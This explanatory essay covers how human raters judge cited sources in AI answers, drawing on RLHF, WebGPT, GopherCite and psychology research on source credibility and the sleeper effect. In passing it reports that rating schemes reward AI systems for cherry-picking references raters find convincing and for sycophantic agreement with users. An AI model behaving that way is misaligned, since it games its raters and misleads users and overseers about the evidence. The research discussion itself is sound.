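# How well human raters judge the credibility of sources cited in AI answers

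## What is a rater asked to judge when an AI answer cites its sources?

Many AI systems answer a question with a few paragraphs of text and links to the web pages the text is based on. The links let readers check the answer. They also help raters, the people an AI developer pays or invites to score answers or choose between them so that it can evaluate or train a system. A rater has to form some view of a cited answer's sources, meaning the author, publisher, institution or platform behind each document, and has often never heard of them.

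In 2021, the AI systems that cited sources in their answers were research prototypes. By 2023, search products such as Bing Chat and Perplexity offered cited answers to the public. Chat assistants have since increasingly adopted web search, according to a digest of a research abstract on the site OpenTrain AI. By 2026, it was common to see a row of links under an answer.

### How ratings train a model

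A language model first learns, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word. Prediction alone does not make it answer well, so developers add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) sets out the usual procedure in four steps:

1. Raters rank several possible outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness.
2. If several raters ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings.
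3. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which can give a score to any answer at all, including answers that no human has seen.
4. The developer adjusts the answering model so that it more often produces answers with high scores.

Some newer methods skip the last two steps and train on the human comparisons directly, but they depend on the raters just as much.

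Raters are typically crowdsourced workers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), though companies also ask ordinary users to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Raters' instructions can be very short. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) gave raters two replies and a scale from 1 to 8, and asked them to favour "whatever answer you personally find more useful".

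In its common form the reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores are each predicted to be chosen 50% of the time, and an answer that leads by one point is predicted to be chosen about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for truth or source quality, so either can affect the scores only through the raters' choices.

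Random rater errors average out over many ratings, but a reward model learns shared errors as if they were real preferences. Suppose attentive raters would prefer a sound answer to a poor one 90% of the time, and a fifth of all clicks are careless coin flips. The sound answer still wins 82% of the comparisons, so with enough ratings the reward model will learn to score it higher. Now suppose the poor answer links to a page with an impressive logo, and 70% of raters choose it for that reason. A reward model that fits those choices will score the poor answer about 0.85 points higher, and ten times as many raters of the same kind would only make that figure more precise.

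Real ratings contain both random errors and systematic biases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists mistakes and disagreements among the problems with preference data, along with biases toward longer answers and toward wrong answers that read fluently. The standard preference model mostly ignores this distinction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the model treats all raters as if they shared one underlying preference, when in practice they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) concludes from earlier research on annotators that variation in their labels is often structured rather than purely random.

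The last step of training can then enlarge the error, because it searches for the answers that score highest. A system that drafts 64 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep an overrated answer more often than a system that drafts only one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses one such case mathematically. If raters, other things being equal, reward answers that agree with the user over answers that are true, the reward model can learn "agreement is good" as a general rule, even from data that covers both sides of an issue. The analysis does not cover citations, but its reasoning should apply to any feature of a source that many raters overrate. If it does, systems trained on their ratings will pick up common human habits in judging sources.

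### Truth, support and credibility

Suppose someone asks when the lighthouse at Port Ansel, an invented town, went dark. An AI system answers "in 1962" and links to the website of a firm that lets holiday cottages nearby. A rater could ask any of these questions:

- **Truth:** did the lighthouse go dark in 1962?
- **Support:** does the firm's page give that date?
- **Credibility:** does a cottage firm deserve belief about the history of a lighthouse?

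Whether a cited page supports a claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the source is reliable are separate questions. The page may give the date as 1962 while the keeper's log shows 1926, so the claim is supported but false. Or the page may describe the lighthouse without giving a date, so the citation fails even though 1962 might be right. The source's reliability doesn't settle whether the claim is true either, since a careless website is sometimes correct by luck and a good archive can contain a misprint.

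Credibility is how far a source deserves belief on a particular matter. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale, who studied persuasion in the mid-twentieth century, divided it into two parts, a division still in use. *Expertise* is whether the source is in a position to know, and *trustworthiness* is whether one can expect it to say honestly what it knows. The cottage firm has no obvious reason to lie about a lighthouse, but it probably copied the date from somewhere, so its weakness there is expertise. On whether its cottages are quiet at night, its weakness is trustworthiness, because it knows the answer but has a motive to shade it. A single grade for a website would hide the fact that the same source can deserve belief on one question and not on another.

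The three questions also take different amounts of effort to answer. To check support, a rater needs the answer and the cited page. Checking truth may take an afternoon of research or a specialist's training. Judging credibility falls somewhere in between, and often requires information that isn't on the page.

### What WebGPT's raters did

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) dealt with this problem by asking raters mainly whether the cited sources supported the answer. WebGPT was an early OpenAI system that gave the language model GPT-3 a simple text browser. It searched Bing, followed links, copied passages, and wrote a paragraph-length answer citing those passages, each with the title and domain name of its page. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

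Nakano and colleagues had answers include references largely to help the raters. They argued that it is very hard to judge the accuracy of an arbitrary claim, and much easier to judge how well a set of sources supports it. They also expected raters to agree more often about support, which would make the training data less noisy.

Fifty-six contractors, most of whom had a university degree, supplied the comparisons and some browsing demonstrations. The five most active produced about half of the data, so the habits of a few people had a large influence on it. Each contractor completed a paid trial and received a video and a detailed instruction document. A comparison took about ten minutes. The rater read the first answer and its references, rated the trustworthiness of any reference that the answer relied on, and marked each claim for its relevance and level of support. After doing the same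 for the second answer, the rater compared the two on several points, such as unsupported information and coherence, and then on overall usefulness. The rater was supposed to give unsupported information the most weight in that final judgment.

WebGPT's raters had to judge sources more than once. The instructions stressed trustworthy references and defined a supported claim as one "either backed up by a reliable reference, or common knowledge". Under that definition, a claim that appears word for word on the cited page could still count as unsupported if the rater distrusted the page. OpenAI did not require raters to do research beyond the references, saying that it "would have been difficult and subjective". A rater who did not know a website could presumably judge it by its name, its title, the extract and their own prior beliefs.

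The reward model was trained only on raters' final verdicts, with "much better" and "better" merged into one label, so a low mark for a source mattered only if it changed which answer won. Nakano and colleagues did try training the model to predict some of the other marks as well, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. For most of the project, raters had to complete the intermediate steps in only a tenth of the comparisons.

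In a separate evaluation, OpenAI had new contractors compare WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit. It removed the citations and told these contractors to use a search engine to check any claim that was not obvious. The raters who could see the sources were not required to do research.

Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT sometimes quoted from "highly unreliable sources" when answering questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to draw out popular misconceptions. When asked whether a wish made after a dream would succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They guessed that the problem arose because these questions differed so much from the ELI5 questions used in training. They suggested training on deliberately difficult questions and paying close attention to how raters judge the trustworthiness of sources.

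The WebGPT paper also concedes that the rating procedure gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, whether or not they reflect the evidence fairly, and it predicts that this will get worse with more capable models. It acknowledges that not everyone is likely to agree with its rules for rating trustworthiness, though WebGPT did not seem to have learned much of their nuance anyway. OpenAI's public post about the system left "What makes a source reliable?" as an open question.

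### What GopherCite's raters did

A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind system that left raters even less to judge about sources. GopherCite passed the user's question to Google Search, read the resulting pages, and gave a short answer with a single quotation as evidence. The software could force the quotation to match the page exactly, so raters did not have to check for invented quotes.

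For each answer, a rater could tick two boxes: *plausible*, if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and *supported*, if the evidence was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. The rater then chose a preferred answer. The rater was supposed to prefer an answer with both ticks to one without both, but could otherwise favour the answer that was more helpful, used more natural English or required less reading.

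The raters came from a crowdsourcing platform and had to live in the United Kingdom, speak English as a first language and hold at least an undergraduate degree. To supply training data, they also had to match the researchers' judgments on 85% of test comparisons. Of the first 100 candidates, 24 passed, and the pool grew to 113. This test removes careless raters, but it can't correct for mistakes the researchers also make, and it may even select for raters who share them.

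These raters received almost no guidance on source quality. The interface showed the title of the page but hid its address, because Menick and colleagues wanted raters to assess the evidence in isolation. The instructions prohibited Google Search and all other outside tools, described the evidence as a quotation from Wikipedia, and added: "For this task, assume that Wikipedia is always correct." Raters therefore did not have to judge whether the source was credible. The assumption did not fully fit GopherCite, which drew on the open web for many of its questions, and the paper does not explain what raters were to assume about other sites.

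An answer's truth did matter in one case. A rater who happened to know that an answer was false was supposed to mark it as not supported, even if the quotation supported it. The result would then depend on what that rater knew.

The DeepMind team used a different rule when it compared GopherCite's answers with Reddit answers that contained links. Raters could see web addresses, and the instructions invited them to consider how reliable each page was likely to be from its address or title. They still could not open the page or search for anything about it, so any judgment of reliability relied on surface cues, the visible features that people take as signs of credibility. The team used this comparison to evaluate the system, and the instructions let each rater decide whether reliability should count at all.

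Menick and colleagues measured the gap between support and truth under such rules. On TruthfulQA questions, raters found 59.3% of one GopherCite version's answers both plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers without the evidence, against lists of correct and incorrect answers, only 22.2% counted as truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system had answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest they knew the claim was untrue, but they were applying a rule about support, and the answer met it. Truthful answers to questions like this may be at a disadvantage, because the system needs something to quote and few web pages state that a soft drink does not cause wings to grow.

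Red Bull's slogan is a problem of interpretation more than of bad sources, but Menick and colleagues acknowledge that bad sources are a problem too. GopherCite relied on whatever Google Search returned, and the team took no explicit steps to guard against untrustworthy pages. A genuine quotation could also mislead a rater, for instance if it comes from a study that the rater doesn't know several others failed to replicate. The team considered a list of approved sources but rejected it as a full solution, because even Wikipedia contains errors and biases and no list would cover every claim of interest. Because judging a source is difficult, they thought it more promising to help the rater, for instance with a second AI system that looks for evidence against the answer.

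## How much does the source of a message change what people believe?

Hiding web addresses from raters, as DeepMind did with GopherCite, makes sense only if a source's name can change how people react to the same words. Psychologists have tested this since the mid-twentieth century by giving readers identical texts attributed to different sources. The source usually makes a moderate difference at first, and about half of that difference is gone a few weeks later.

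### The Yale experiment

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran the classic test on students in a history course at Yale. The students filled out what looked like a general opinion survey, giving their views on four current controversies and rating the trustworthiness of a long list of authors and publications. Five days later, the senior experimenter, posing as a guest lecturer, handed out booklets of four articles, each ending with the name of its supposed source.

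Each article had a version for and a version against, and both versions appeared under both sources, so the text did not depend on the source named. The percentage after each name is the share of students who rated that source trustworthy. Net opinion change is the share of readers who moved towards the article's position minus the share who moved away from it.

| Question | High-credibility source | Low-credibility source | Net opinion change (high / low) |
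|---|---|---|---|
| Should antihistamines stay on sale without a prescription? | *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine* (94.7%) | A mass-circulation picture magazine (5.9%) | 22.6% / 13.3% |
| Is a practicable atomic submarine possible at present? | Robert Oppenheimer (93.7%) | *Pravda* (1.3%) | 36.0% / 0.0% |
| Is the steel industry to blame for the steel shortage? | *Bulletin of National Resources Planning Board* (80.9%) | A right-wing newspaper columnist (17.0%) | 22.9% / −3.8% |
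| Will television reduce the number of cinemas by 1955? | *Fortune* (89.2%) | A film-gossip columnist (21.2%) | 12.9% / 16.7% |

Across all four topics, net change was 23.0% for the credible sources and 6.6% for the others. These figures come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions, or about 30 readers for each source on each topic.

The results varied a great deal by topic. *Pravda* produced no net change in opinion, while the gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*. Readers presumably doubted *Pravda*'s honesty. A gossip columnist is more likely to lack expertise, and this one may well have known something about cinemas. The experiment can't show whether doubts about trustworthiness do more damage than doubts about expertise, because the subject changed along with the source. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five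 decades of such research and found that the more credible source is generally more persuasive, although high credibility can be a liability under certain conditions.

The students learned about equally well from both kinds of source. On a factual quiz straight after reading, they answered 84.0% of questions correctly for credible sources and 81.5% for the others. They understood the articles from *Pravda* and the columnists but did not accept them.

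Hovland and Weiss asked students whether the facts in each article justified its conclusion, which is close to asking whether evidence supports a claim. Among students who already agreed with the article, 71.7% said yes when the source was credible and 51.2% when it was not. Among the rest, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. The articles were identical, so the difference must have come from the source's name alone. Even if support is easier to judge than truth, a rater's opinion of the source can still affect the answer. The effect is probably smaller when the rater only has to check whether a page gives a particular date.

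### Four weeks later

Hovland and Weiss gave the students the same questionnaire again after four weeks, without warning. Agreement with the credible sources had dropped by 10.7 percentage points, and agreement with the other sources had risen by 7.4. The net change since before the reading was now about 12% for the credible sources and 14% for the others, so the credible sources no longer had an advantage.

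The rise is an example of the *sleeper effect*, in which a message that readers at first discount gains influence with time. Hovland and two colleagues had coined the term in 1949 to describe how a US Army film changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They guessed that viewers forgot the source of the message sooner than the message itself.

The Yale students' memories only partly fit that guess. Depending on the group, 86% to 93% could name an article's source right after reading it, and 55% to 77% still could four weeks later. Recall was worst among students who had not already shared an untrustworthy source's view, the ones it could still persuade, but more than half of them remembered the source.

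Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed *dissociation*, in which readers may still know who said something but no longer think of the source when they think about the topic. If so, reminding them of the source should bring their doubt back.

Later researchers struggled to reproduce the sleeper effect, partly because the term covered two patterns. In a *relative* sleeper effect, the gap between good and bad sources narrows, which can happen because people forget what the good source told them. In an *absolute* sleeper effect, agreement with the discredited message rises, and by more than it does among people who never saw the message. Seven tests in the 1970s, with 656 participants, found only the relative kind. *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (Greenwald, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1986) used the effect's 40-year history as an example of confirmation bias, in which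 researchers keep revising a procedure until it gives the result their theory predicts.

Two years later, the same team reported that it could reliably produce the sleeper effect after all. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, ran 17 experiments and identified three conditions that helped. Participants noted the message's main arguments, learned the reason to doubt it only after reading it, and then immediately rated the communicator's trustworthiness.

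Pratkanis and colleagues explained this by *differential decay*. The message and the reason to doubt it act like opposing messages that fade at different speeds. Suppose an article raises a reader's opinion of a claim by 10 points, and learning the article's source lowers it by 10. If 6 points of the increase and 2 points of the decrease remain six weeks later, the reader's opinion is 4 points higher than it was before the article. The theory assumes that what people learn first lasts longer, so the reason for doubt has to come after the message.

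In their last experiment, participants read an article against a four-day working week, along with a note stating that its conclusion was wrong. Agreement rose by 0.30 standard deviations over the next six weeks when the note came after the article, but fell by 0.08 when the note came first. Dissociation alone doesn't obviously explain this difference, so the result favours differential decay. The two accounts are still hard to separate completely, because no memory test can prove that a memory is gone rather than hard to retrieve.

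### What 72 sets of results show

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of results from studies that measured opinions at least twice after a message. Most participants were American university students, and the average gap before the follow-up was 18 days.

Immediately after reading, people agreed more with a message when it came with a reason to accept it, such as a credible source, than when it came with a reason to doubt it (effect size 0.45). The average reader in the first group would agree with the message more than about 67% of readers in the second. By the follow-up, the effect size had fallen to 0.24.

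Hovland and Weiss had no group that read an article without a source, so they couldn't tell whether trusted sources raise belief or distrusted ones lower it. Kumkale and Albarracín could compare messages that came with a reason to accept or doubt them with messages that came with neither. A reason to accept the message increased persuasion by only 0.09, which may be no effect at all, while a reason to doubt it reduced persuasion by 0.31. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that people treat a source as credible when they are told nothing about it.

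The penalty for a bad source had also worn off by the follow-up. People who had received a reason for doubt agreed with the message about as much as people who had not (a difference of 0.02), and more than people who had never read it (a difference of 0.30).

An actual rise in agreement, called an absolute sleeper effect, was less common. Agreement with discounted messages rose by 0.08 on average, but it rose as much in groups that had read nothing, so the overall pattern was only a relative sleeper effect. The absolute effect appeared when the reason for doubt came after the message and readers were well placed to think about the arguments, because they saw the message more than once, knew the subject or had a stake in it. Their agreement rose by 0.25 on average. When the reason for doubt came first, similar readers showed no reliable change.

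Much of that evidence concerns disclaimers stating that a message was false. These always came after the message and produced a gain of 0.22. Non-credible sources produced a gain of only 0.02. The gain was 0.09 when readers learned of the source after the message, but the margin of error for that figure includes zero. The evidence for a true sleeper effect is therefore weak when the only problem is a dubious source, although there is much better evidence that the initial penalty fades.

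Later experiments also find that source information affects beliefs less as time passes. In *Source memory for advertisements*, participants rated product claims that carried either an advertising label or the name of a trustworthy testing source. The label made a large difference when they first read the claims and a much smaller one at a later test. According to the subtitle of *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, warning labels on false news stories "help briefly, but bias returns with time".

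Albarracín and colleagues (2017) argue that the reverse can also happen. If readers focus mainly on a credible source, they may remember the source longer than the weak arguments that came with it, and the message can then gain influence because of the source's credibility.

### When readers lean on the name

Two theories from the 1980s describe when people rely on a message's source instead of its arguments. In the *elaboration likelihood model*, a person who is able and motivated to think about a message takes the central route and weighs its arguments. A person who lacks the time, knowledge or interest takes the peripheral route and relies on something easier to judge, such as the speaker's credentials. Opinions formed by the central route tend to last longer.

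The *heuristic-systematic model* has a similar distinction between simple rules ("experts are usually right") and careful analysis. In this model, people also think only as much as they need to feel confident enough, and they can use both methods at once. For example, someone might find an argument convincing and still hold back because of who made it.

Both models predict that a hurried rater who knows little about the subject will rely on the source, because recognising a famous journal takes less time and knowledge than weighing the arguments.

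The evidence supports a narrower version of this prediction. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 54 sets of results, many of them from the same studies as the earlier review. The immediate effect of source credibility was 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the statistical model, according to the summary in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. Readers who knew or cared less about the topic relied more on the source only when they had no existing opinion and could not easily form one from the message. In that case, the effect of the source faded quickly. People with a settled view presumably consulted that view instead.

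The size of the effect is similar online. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* pooled 18 experiments with 14,188 participants and found that credibility cues raised the perceived credibility of posts by g = 0.307, an effect size corrected for small samples. Cues about the source had a larger effect than signs of approval from other users. The experiments measured how credible a post seemed, which is not quite the same as whether people came to believe it.

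Both of Kumkale's reviews left out experiments in which participants failed to see the intended difference between the sources, so their figures describe readers who can tell a good source from a bad one. Raters often can't tell the difference when they are looking at an unfamiliar web address.

### When a rater sees the citation last

These experiments did not study people rating AI answers, so applying the results to raters is an inference. A typical rater reads a fluent answer before reaching the links at the end, much as the Yale students read the message before seeing the name of its source.

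A rater who recognises a disreputable source after reading a claim will probably still take the source into account. Kumkale and Albarracín studied messages that came with a reason to doubt them, comparing readers' first reactions with the opinions of people who had read nothing. The messages moved opinion by 0.11 when readers were well placed to think and the reason for doubt came last, against 0.29 in the other conditions, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Raters also give their verdict within minutes, with the citation still on the screen, so the doubt has little time to fade.

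The larger risk is a source the rater has never heard of. An unfamiliar name gives the rater no reason to doubt the answer, and if people believe unlabelled messages by default, fluent prose will probably make the answer seem credible whether the source is good or bad. Raters who have no opinion on the subject and no way to form one are also the most likely to be swayed by a superficial sign of authority.

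Fading could still matter over a longer period. A rater might reject a claim about a herbal remedy in March because it comes from the seller's website, then see the claim in another answer in April, without a citation. By then the claim may seem familiar, and the rater may not remember why he or she rejected it. WebGPT's instructions counted "common knowledge" as supported, so a rater following a similar rule could approve the claim this time.

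## Do readers notice and remember which source said what?

Readers have to notice a dubious source before they can discount it, and they have to remember which claims came from it to keep discounting them. Psychologists call this skill *sourcing*, which means paying attention to who produced a document, when and why, and using that to interpret its content. Historians do it almost every time they read, but most other readers need a prompt. A contradiction between two sources is one of the few prompts that researchers have tested in detail.

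### Historians and students at Lexington

Wineburg (1991), in *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, had eight historians and eight high-school students each read eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, the opening clash of the American Revolution, and say aloud whatever came to mind. The documents included eyewitness accounts, a school textbook and a passage from a novel. The participants also ranked the documents by how much they trusted them as historical sources.

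The historians looked at where a document came from before reading its text 98% of the time, compared with 31% for the students.

Knowledge of the Revolution doesn't explain the gap. The students had taken four years of history, and two of them outscored one of the historians on a quiz about the period. A medievalist who got only a third of the questions right still recognised that a letter from the colonists' side was meant to win over English readers while professing loyalty to the king. Wineburg concluded that the two groups had different beliefs about what a text is. The students collected information from it, while the historians treated it as something a person had written for a purpose.

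The historians and students differed most clearly over the textbook. Its passage described the colonists as standing their ground, which accounts from both the British and American sides contradict. The historians ranked it last, below the novel. One of the best students ranked it first because he thought it was "just reporting the facts". Wineburg suspects that textbooks encourage this reaction because they rarely include the "perhaps" and "it seems" that historians use to show they are interpreting evidence.

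Both students and historians sometimes lost track of which source said what. One student remarked that the details in the novel would be unreliable, but he had absorbed some of them by the last document. This resembles the sleeper effect, in which a message can still persuade people after their doubts about its source fade. One historian remembered the source of a detail no better than the student did, but he checked. He half-remembered a description of the colonists' battle formation, leafed back to find it, saw that it came from the novel and burst out laughing.

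Sixteen readers are too few to reliably estimate the percentages for historians or students in general, and all the historians had trained at leading American universities. Still, one or two unusual readers could not explain a gap this wide.

### How a reader can store two conflicting documents

In 1999, the psychologists Perfetti, Rouet and Britt described what a good reader remembers after reading several texts, and called it the *documents model*. Suppose someone reads both the cottage firm's website, which dates the end of the Port Ansel lighthouse to 1962, and the keeper's log, which dates it to 1926. According to *The Discrepancy-Induced Source Comprehension (D-ISC) Model*, a review of this research, the reader's memory would have these parts:

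1. **A model of the content.** The reader combines the two documents into one picture: there was a lighthouse, it went dark, and the year is in dispute.
2. **A record of each source.** The website belongs to a firm that wants holiday guests and is writing decades later. The log belongs to the keeper, who wrote it on the spot as part of the job.
3. **Links.** Some links join a source to its claims, so that 1962 stays attached to the firm and 1926 to the keeper. Another joins the two sources and marks that they disagree.

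A reader who remembers all of this can explain the conflict. Unlike the firm, the keeper was there, so perhaps someone at the firm swapped two digits when copying the date.

Less usefully, readers may store the two documents separately and never notice the conflict. They may also blend the content and forget where it came from, which the researchers call a *mush model*. A reader who does this may remember both 1926 and 1962 as the year the lighthouse went dark, with no way to choose between them. In theory, readers could also label every fact with its source, but this would take so much effort that few are likely to try.

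The documents model describes how readers keep track of which source said what, but not when they make the effort to do so. It seems to imply that they do this equally well whether the documents agree or disagree, but later experiments suggest that they don't.

### Readers often ignore the source

*Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* summarises four experiments in which Sparks and Rapp (2011) tested whether readers take a source's honesty into account as they read. Participants read interviews in which an honest or a dishonest person described somebody, for example as messy, and then read about that character behaving in a messy or a tidy way. Tidy behaviour should slow readers down less if they distrust the speaker, because they have less reason to be surprised by it. The speaker's honesty made little difference in three of the experiments, and had a clear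 effect only when participants had to judge explicitly how likely the character's later behaviour was.

People also forget sources quickly. In one experiment, 35 American undergraduates read news stories that were only a few sentences long and quoted two sources each. After spending five minutes on a word puzzle, the students took a surprise memory test. When the two sources in a story had agreed, the students could name neither 76% of the time.

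Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) note in *Judging a text by its author* that people on social media, too, often process source information superficially or ignore it completely, but they find that training helps (average effect g = 0.42).

Readers who use source information to judge which texts to trust also tend to understand the subject better. *The Discrepancy-Induced Source Comprehension (D-ISC) Model* cites several teams that found this pattern, including Wiley and colleagues (2009), who studied how students evaluate web pages. Most of this evidence is correlational, and strong readers may simply do both things well, so it doesn't prove that attention to sources causes better understanding.

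### Contradictions send readers back to the source

Braasch, Rouet and colleagues (2012), in *Readers’ use of source information in text comprehension*, studied what makes people look at a source. They gave French undergraduates two-sentence news stories, with a different source for each sentence. In one version of a story, an art critic reports that the public cheered a new show at the Paris opera, and a lighting technician claims that half the audience went home before the interval. In the other version, the critic reports that the public booed, so the two accounts fit together. The versions differed only in that word and the phrase joining the sentences.

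An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. When the accounts conflicted, the students looked at the words naming the sources more often and for longer. They also mentioned more sources in their summaries and remembered more of them afterwards. In a second experiment, Braasch and colleagues removed connecting phrases such as "on the contrary" and varied the students' reason for reading, and students still remembered more sources when the accounts conflicted.

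The proposed explanation has two stages. First, a new sentence automatically brings related information back to mind, including any earlier claim that contradicts it. Second, because the reader can't fit both claims into one picture of the event, they deliberately try to work out who made each claim and why the sources might differ. For example, a critic and a technician can honestly disagree about an evening at the opera. If nothing conflicts, the reader can understand the story without this extra work.

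Two members of the team later repeated the test with other students. An American group mentioned a source 49% of the time when summarizing conflicting stories and 17% of the time when summarizing consistent ones. Among French first-year students the figures were 36.5% and 13%, and it made no difference whether the source was a person or something like a theatre bulletin.

In the memory test with the word puzzle, which came from the same series, students could name at least one of the two sources 51% of the time when the sources disagreed and 24% of the time when they agreed. The small change in wording improved recall considerably, but students still remembered both sources only 11% of the time, and a reader needs both to know who disagreed with whom.

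Many students dealt with the conflict without mentioning a source. Some softened it by writing that many people enjoyed the opera but some left early. Others reported only one version.

### Does this happen with real web pages?

In a two-sentence story, readers see the conflicting claims together, but on the web the claims may be on different sites, so readers have to remember one while reading the other.

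*The Discrepancy-Induced Source Comprehension (D-ISC) Model* describes two German experiments on sports supplements. In one, high-school students read five web pages about L-carnitine and then wrote a recommendation. They referred to more of their sources when one page disagreed with the others about whether it worked. In the other, university students read a page from a commercially biased association and a page from a neutral society. When the pages conflicted, students spent longer on the "about us" information and made more judgments about it aloud. They also trusted the commercial page less than the comparison groups did, but this result is hard to interpret because those groups had read a second page that supported the commercial one, which may have raised their trust in it.

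In *Effects of context and discrepancy when reading multiple documents*, Schoor, Rouet and Britt (2022) ran a stricter test, with 160 German university students and eight topics instead of one. For each topic, students read two texts of about 170 words by different experts and wrote an overview. The experts agreed on half of the topics and contradicted each other on the rest. Contradictions led students to cite sources more often and switch between the texts more, but not to read more. Students who imagined writing for a professor spent about 122 seconds on conflicting texts and 119 on matching ones. For those who imagined preparing a podcast, the times were 106 and 104 seconds. The effect therefore extends to separate documents, but it seems to change how people divide their attention more than how much work they do.

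But Schoor and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by List and colleagues gave university students agreeing and conflicting texts on four topics and found no effect of conflict on sourcing.

### When a contradiction is not enough

A reader first has to notice that two sources conflict. If one text urges people to cut CO2 emissions and another tells them not to worry about greenhouse gases, only a reader who knows that CO2 is a greenhouse gas will see the contradiction. People who know little about a subject are therefore likely to miss conflicts as well as errors.

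How readers think about knowledge also matters. In an Israeli experiment, students read four blog posts about removing salt from seawater. Conflicting posts improved students' grasp of the authors' viewpoints if they already tended to see knowledge as something people argue about and support with evidence, but not if they saw it mainly as a set of fixed facts.

Readers can become more attentive to a source when it contradicts their prior beliefs, but this doesn't happen reliably. German undergraduates who read four texts on the causes of global warming were better at matching claims to the right text when that text contradicted their own view. Norwegian undergraduates read that mobile phones do, or do not, cause cancer. Those who thought phones were dangerous remembered more about the source when they read that phones were safe, but students who thought phones were safe showed no such effect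 when they read the opposite.

Readers can be worse at remembering which source said what when sources agree. Braasch, McCabe and Daniel (2016) had American undergraduates read a series of texts on whether social media is good for society. Sometimes three texts made the same argument, for instance about cyberbullying, and sometimes each argument appeared only once. *The Discrepancy-Induced Source Comprehension (D-ISC) Model* reports that the students remembered the repeated arguments better but were worse at identifying who had made them, and more often credited a claim to another source on the same side.

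All of these experiments told readers who the sources were, usually with a job title or a description. The review suggests that someone who knows nothing about either source may see no point in thinking about them, and may ignore one side or downplay the conflict. None of the experiments it covers tested this directly, but a rater looking at two unfamiliar domain names is in that position.

### When an AI answer merges its sources

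Suppose an AI system finds both the cottage firm's website and the keeper's log, which contradict each other. It writes that the lighthouse at Port Ansel went dark in 1962 and puts two numbered links after the sentence, without mentioning the contradiction. A contradiction prompted the French students to go back to the critic and the technician, but a rater who reads only this answer won't see one. The two links may even suggest that both sources support the date.

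An AI answer resembles a "mush model", in which a reader merges several texts without keeping track of which said what, except that a machine has done the merging. Raters can still find out who claimed what, but only by opening the linked pages. The citation numbers don't show a source's author, date or motive, and every answer reuses the same numbers, which may make them especially hard to remember. In an experiment by Kim and Millis (2006), the same two invented news agencies supplied story after story, and readers did not remember which agency had reported what.

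Kubsch (2026) argues in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that readers automatically check a claim against what they already know, but that fluent, confident prose can lead them to disregard a conflict they notice. He also argues that AI answers remove much of what readers would normally use to judge a source. This is a theory, and Kubsch says that the most important case, in which the AI is confident and wrong, remains untested. Some of Wineburg's students behaved in a roughly similar way, putting the most trust in a textbook written in a single confident voice.

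The experiments above used news stories, web pages and essays, not AI answers, so the idea that merged answers reduce attention to sources is still a hypothesis. A direct test would compare two versions of an answer based on the same two conflicting pages, one that merges them and one that attributes each date to its source, and count how often raters open the links.

The effect may be smaller among raters than among casual readers. Sparks and Rapp's participants considered the source's honesty when their task required a judgment, as WebGPT's rating task did. WebGPT's raters could also see the quoted passages, so an attentive rater could notice if two disagreed. GopherCite showed only one quotation, so there was no second source to contradict it.

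Comparing two answers could also prompt raters to look at the sources. If one answer gives 1962 and the other 1926, the contradiction gives the rater a reason to check who supplied each date. But if both answers repeat the cottage firm's mistake, only the rater's own knowledge can conflict with it, and few raters will know anything about the lighthouse at Port Ansel.

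## What do people look at when they judge an unfamiliar website?

Raters who open a link in an AI answer often land on a website they have never heard of. When researchers asked people to judge websites or watched them search for information, the participants relied heavily on surface cues, such as a site's design or domain name, and on how they had reached the site. Some of these cues are good evidence of credibility, but others are weak evidence because they are so easy to copy.

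### What visitors comment on

Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, gave 2,684 people a task much like a modern rater's. Each person visited a randomly assigned pair of live websites of the same kind, such as two health sites, decided which was more credible, and could leave comments explaining why. The researchers chose 100 sites in ten categories and recruited participants through charities, which received $5 for each supporter who took part.

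Two people sorted the 2,440 comments by topic, and a third settled their disagreements. A comment could count under several topics, so the percentages below add up to more than 100. The table leaves out some of the less common topics.

| Topic of comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Visual design | 46.1% |
| Structure of the information | 28.5% |
| Focus or breadth of the information | 25.1% |
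| Motive of the organisation | 15.5% |
| Accuracy | 14.3% |
| Familiar name or reputation | 14.1% |
| Advertising | 13.8% |
| Bias | 11.6% |
| Who runs the site | 8.8% |
| Links to other organisations | 3.4% |
| Privacy policy | under 1% |
| Correction of errors | none |

One man preferred a finance site in soothing green to one in "jarring purple", though he admitted that his reason was superficial. Some people distrusted polished sites that seemed to be the work of a marketing team. Fogg and colleagues suspect that a site has to look professional enough before visitors consider anything else.

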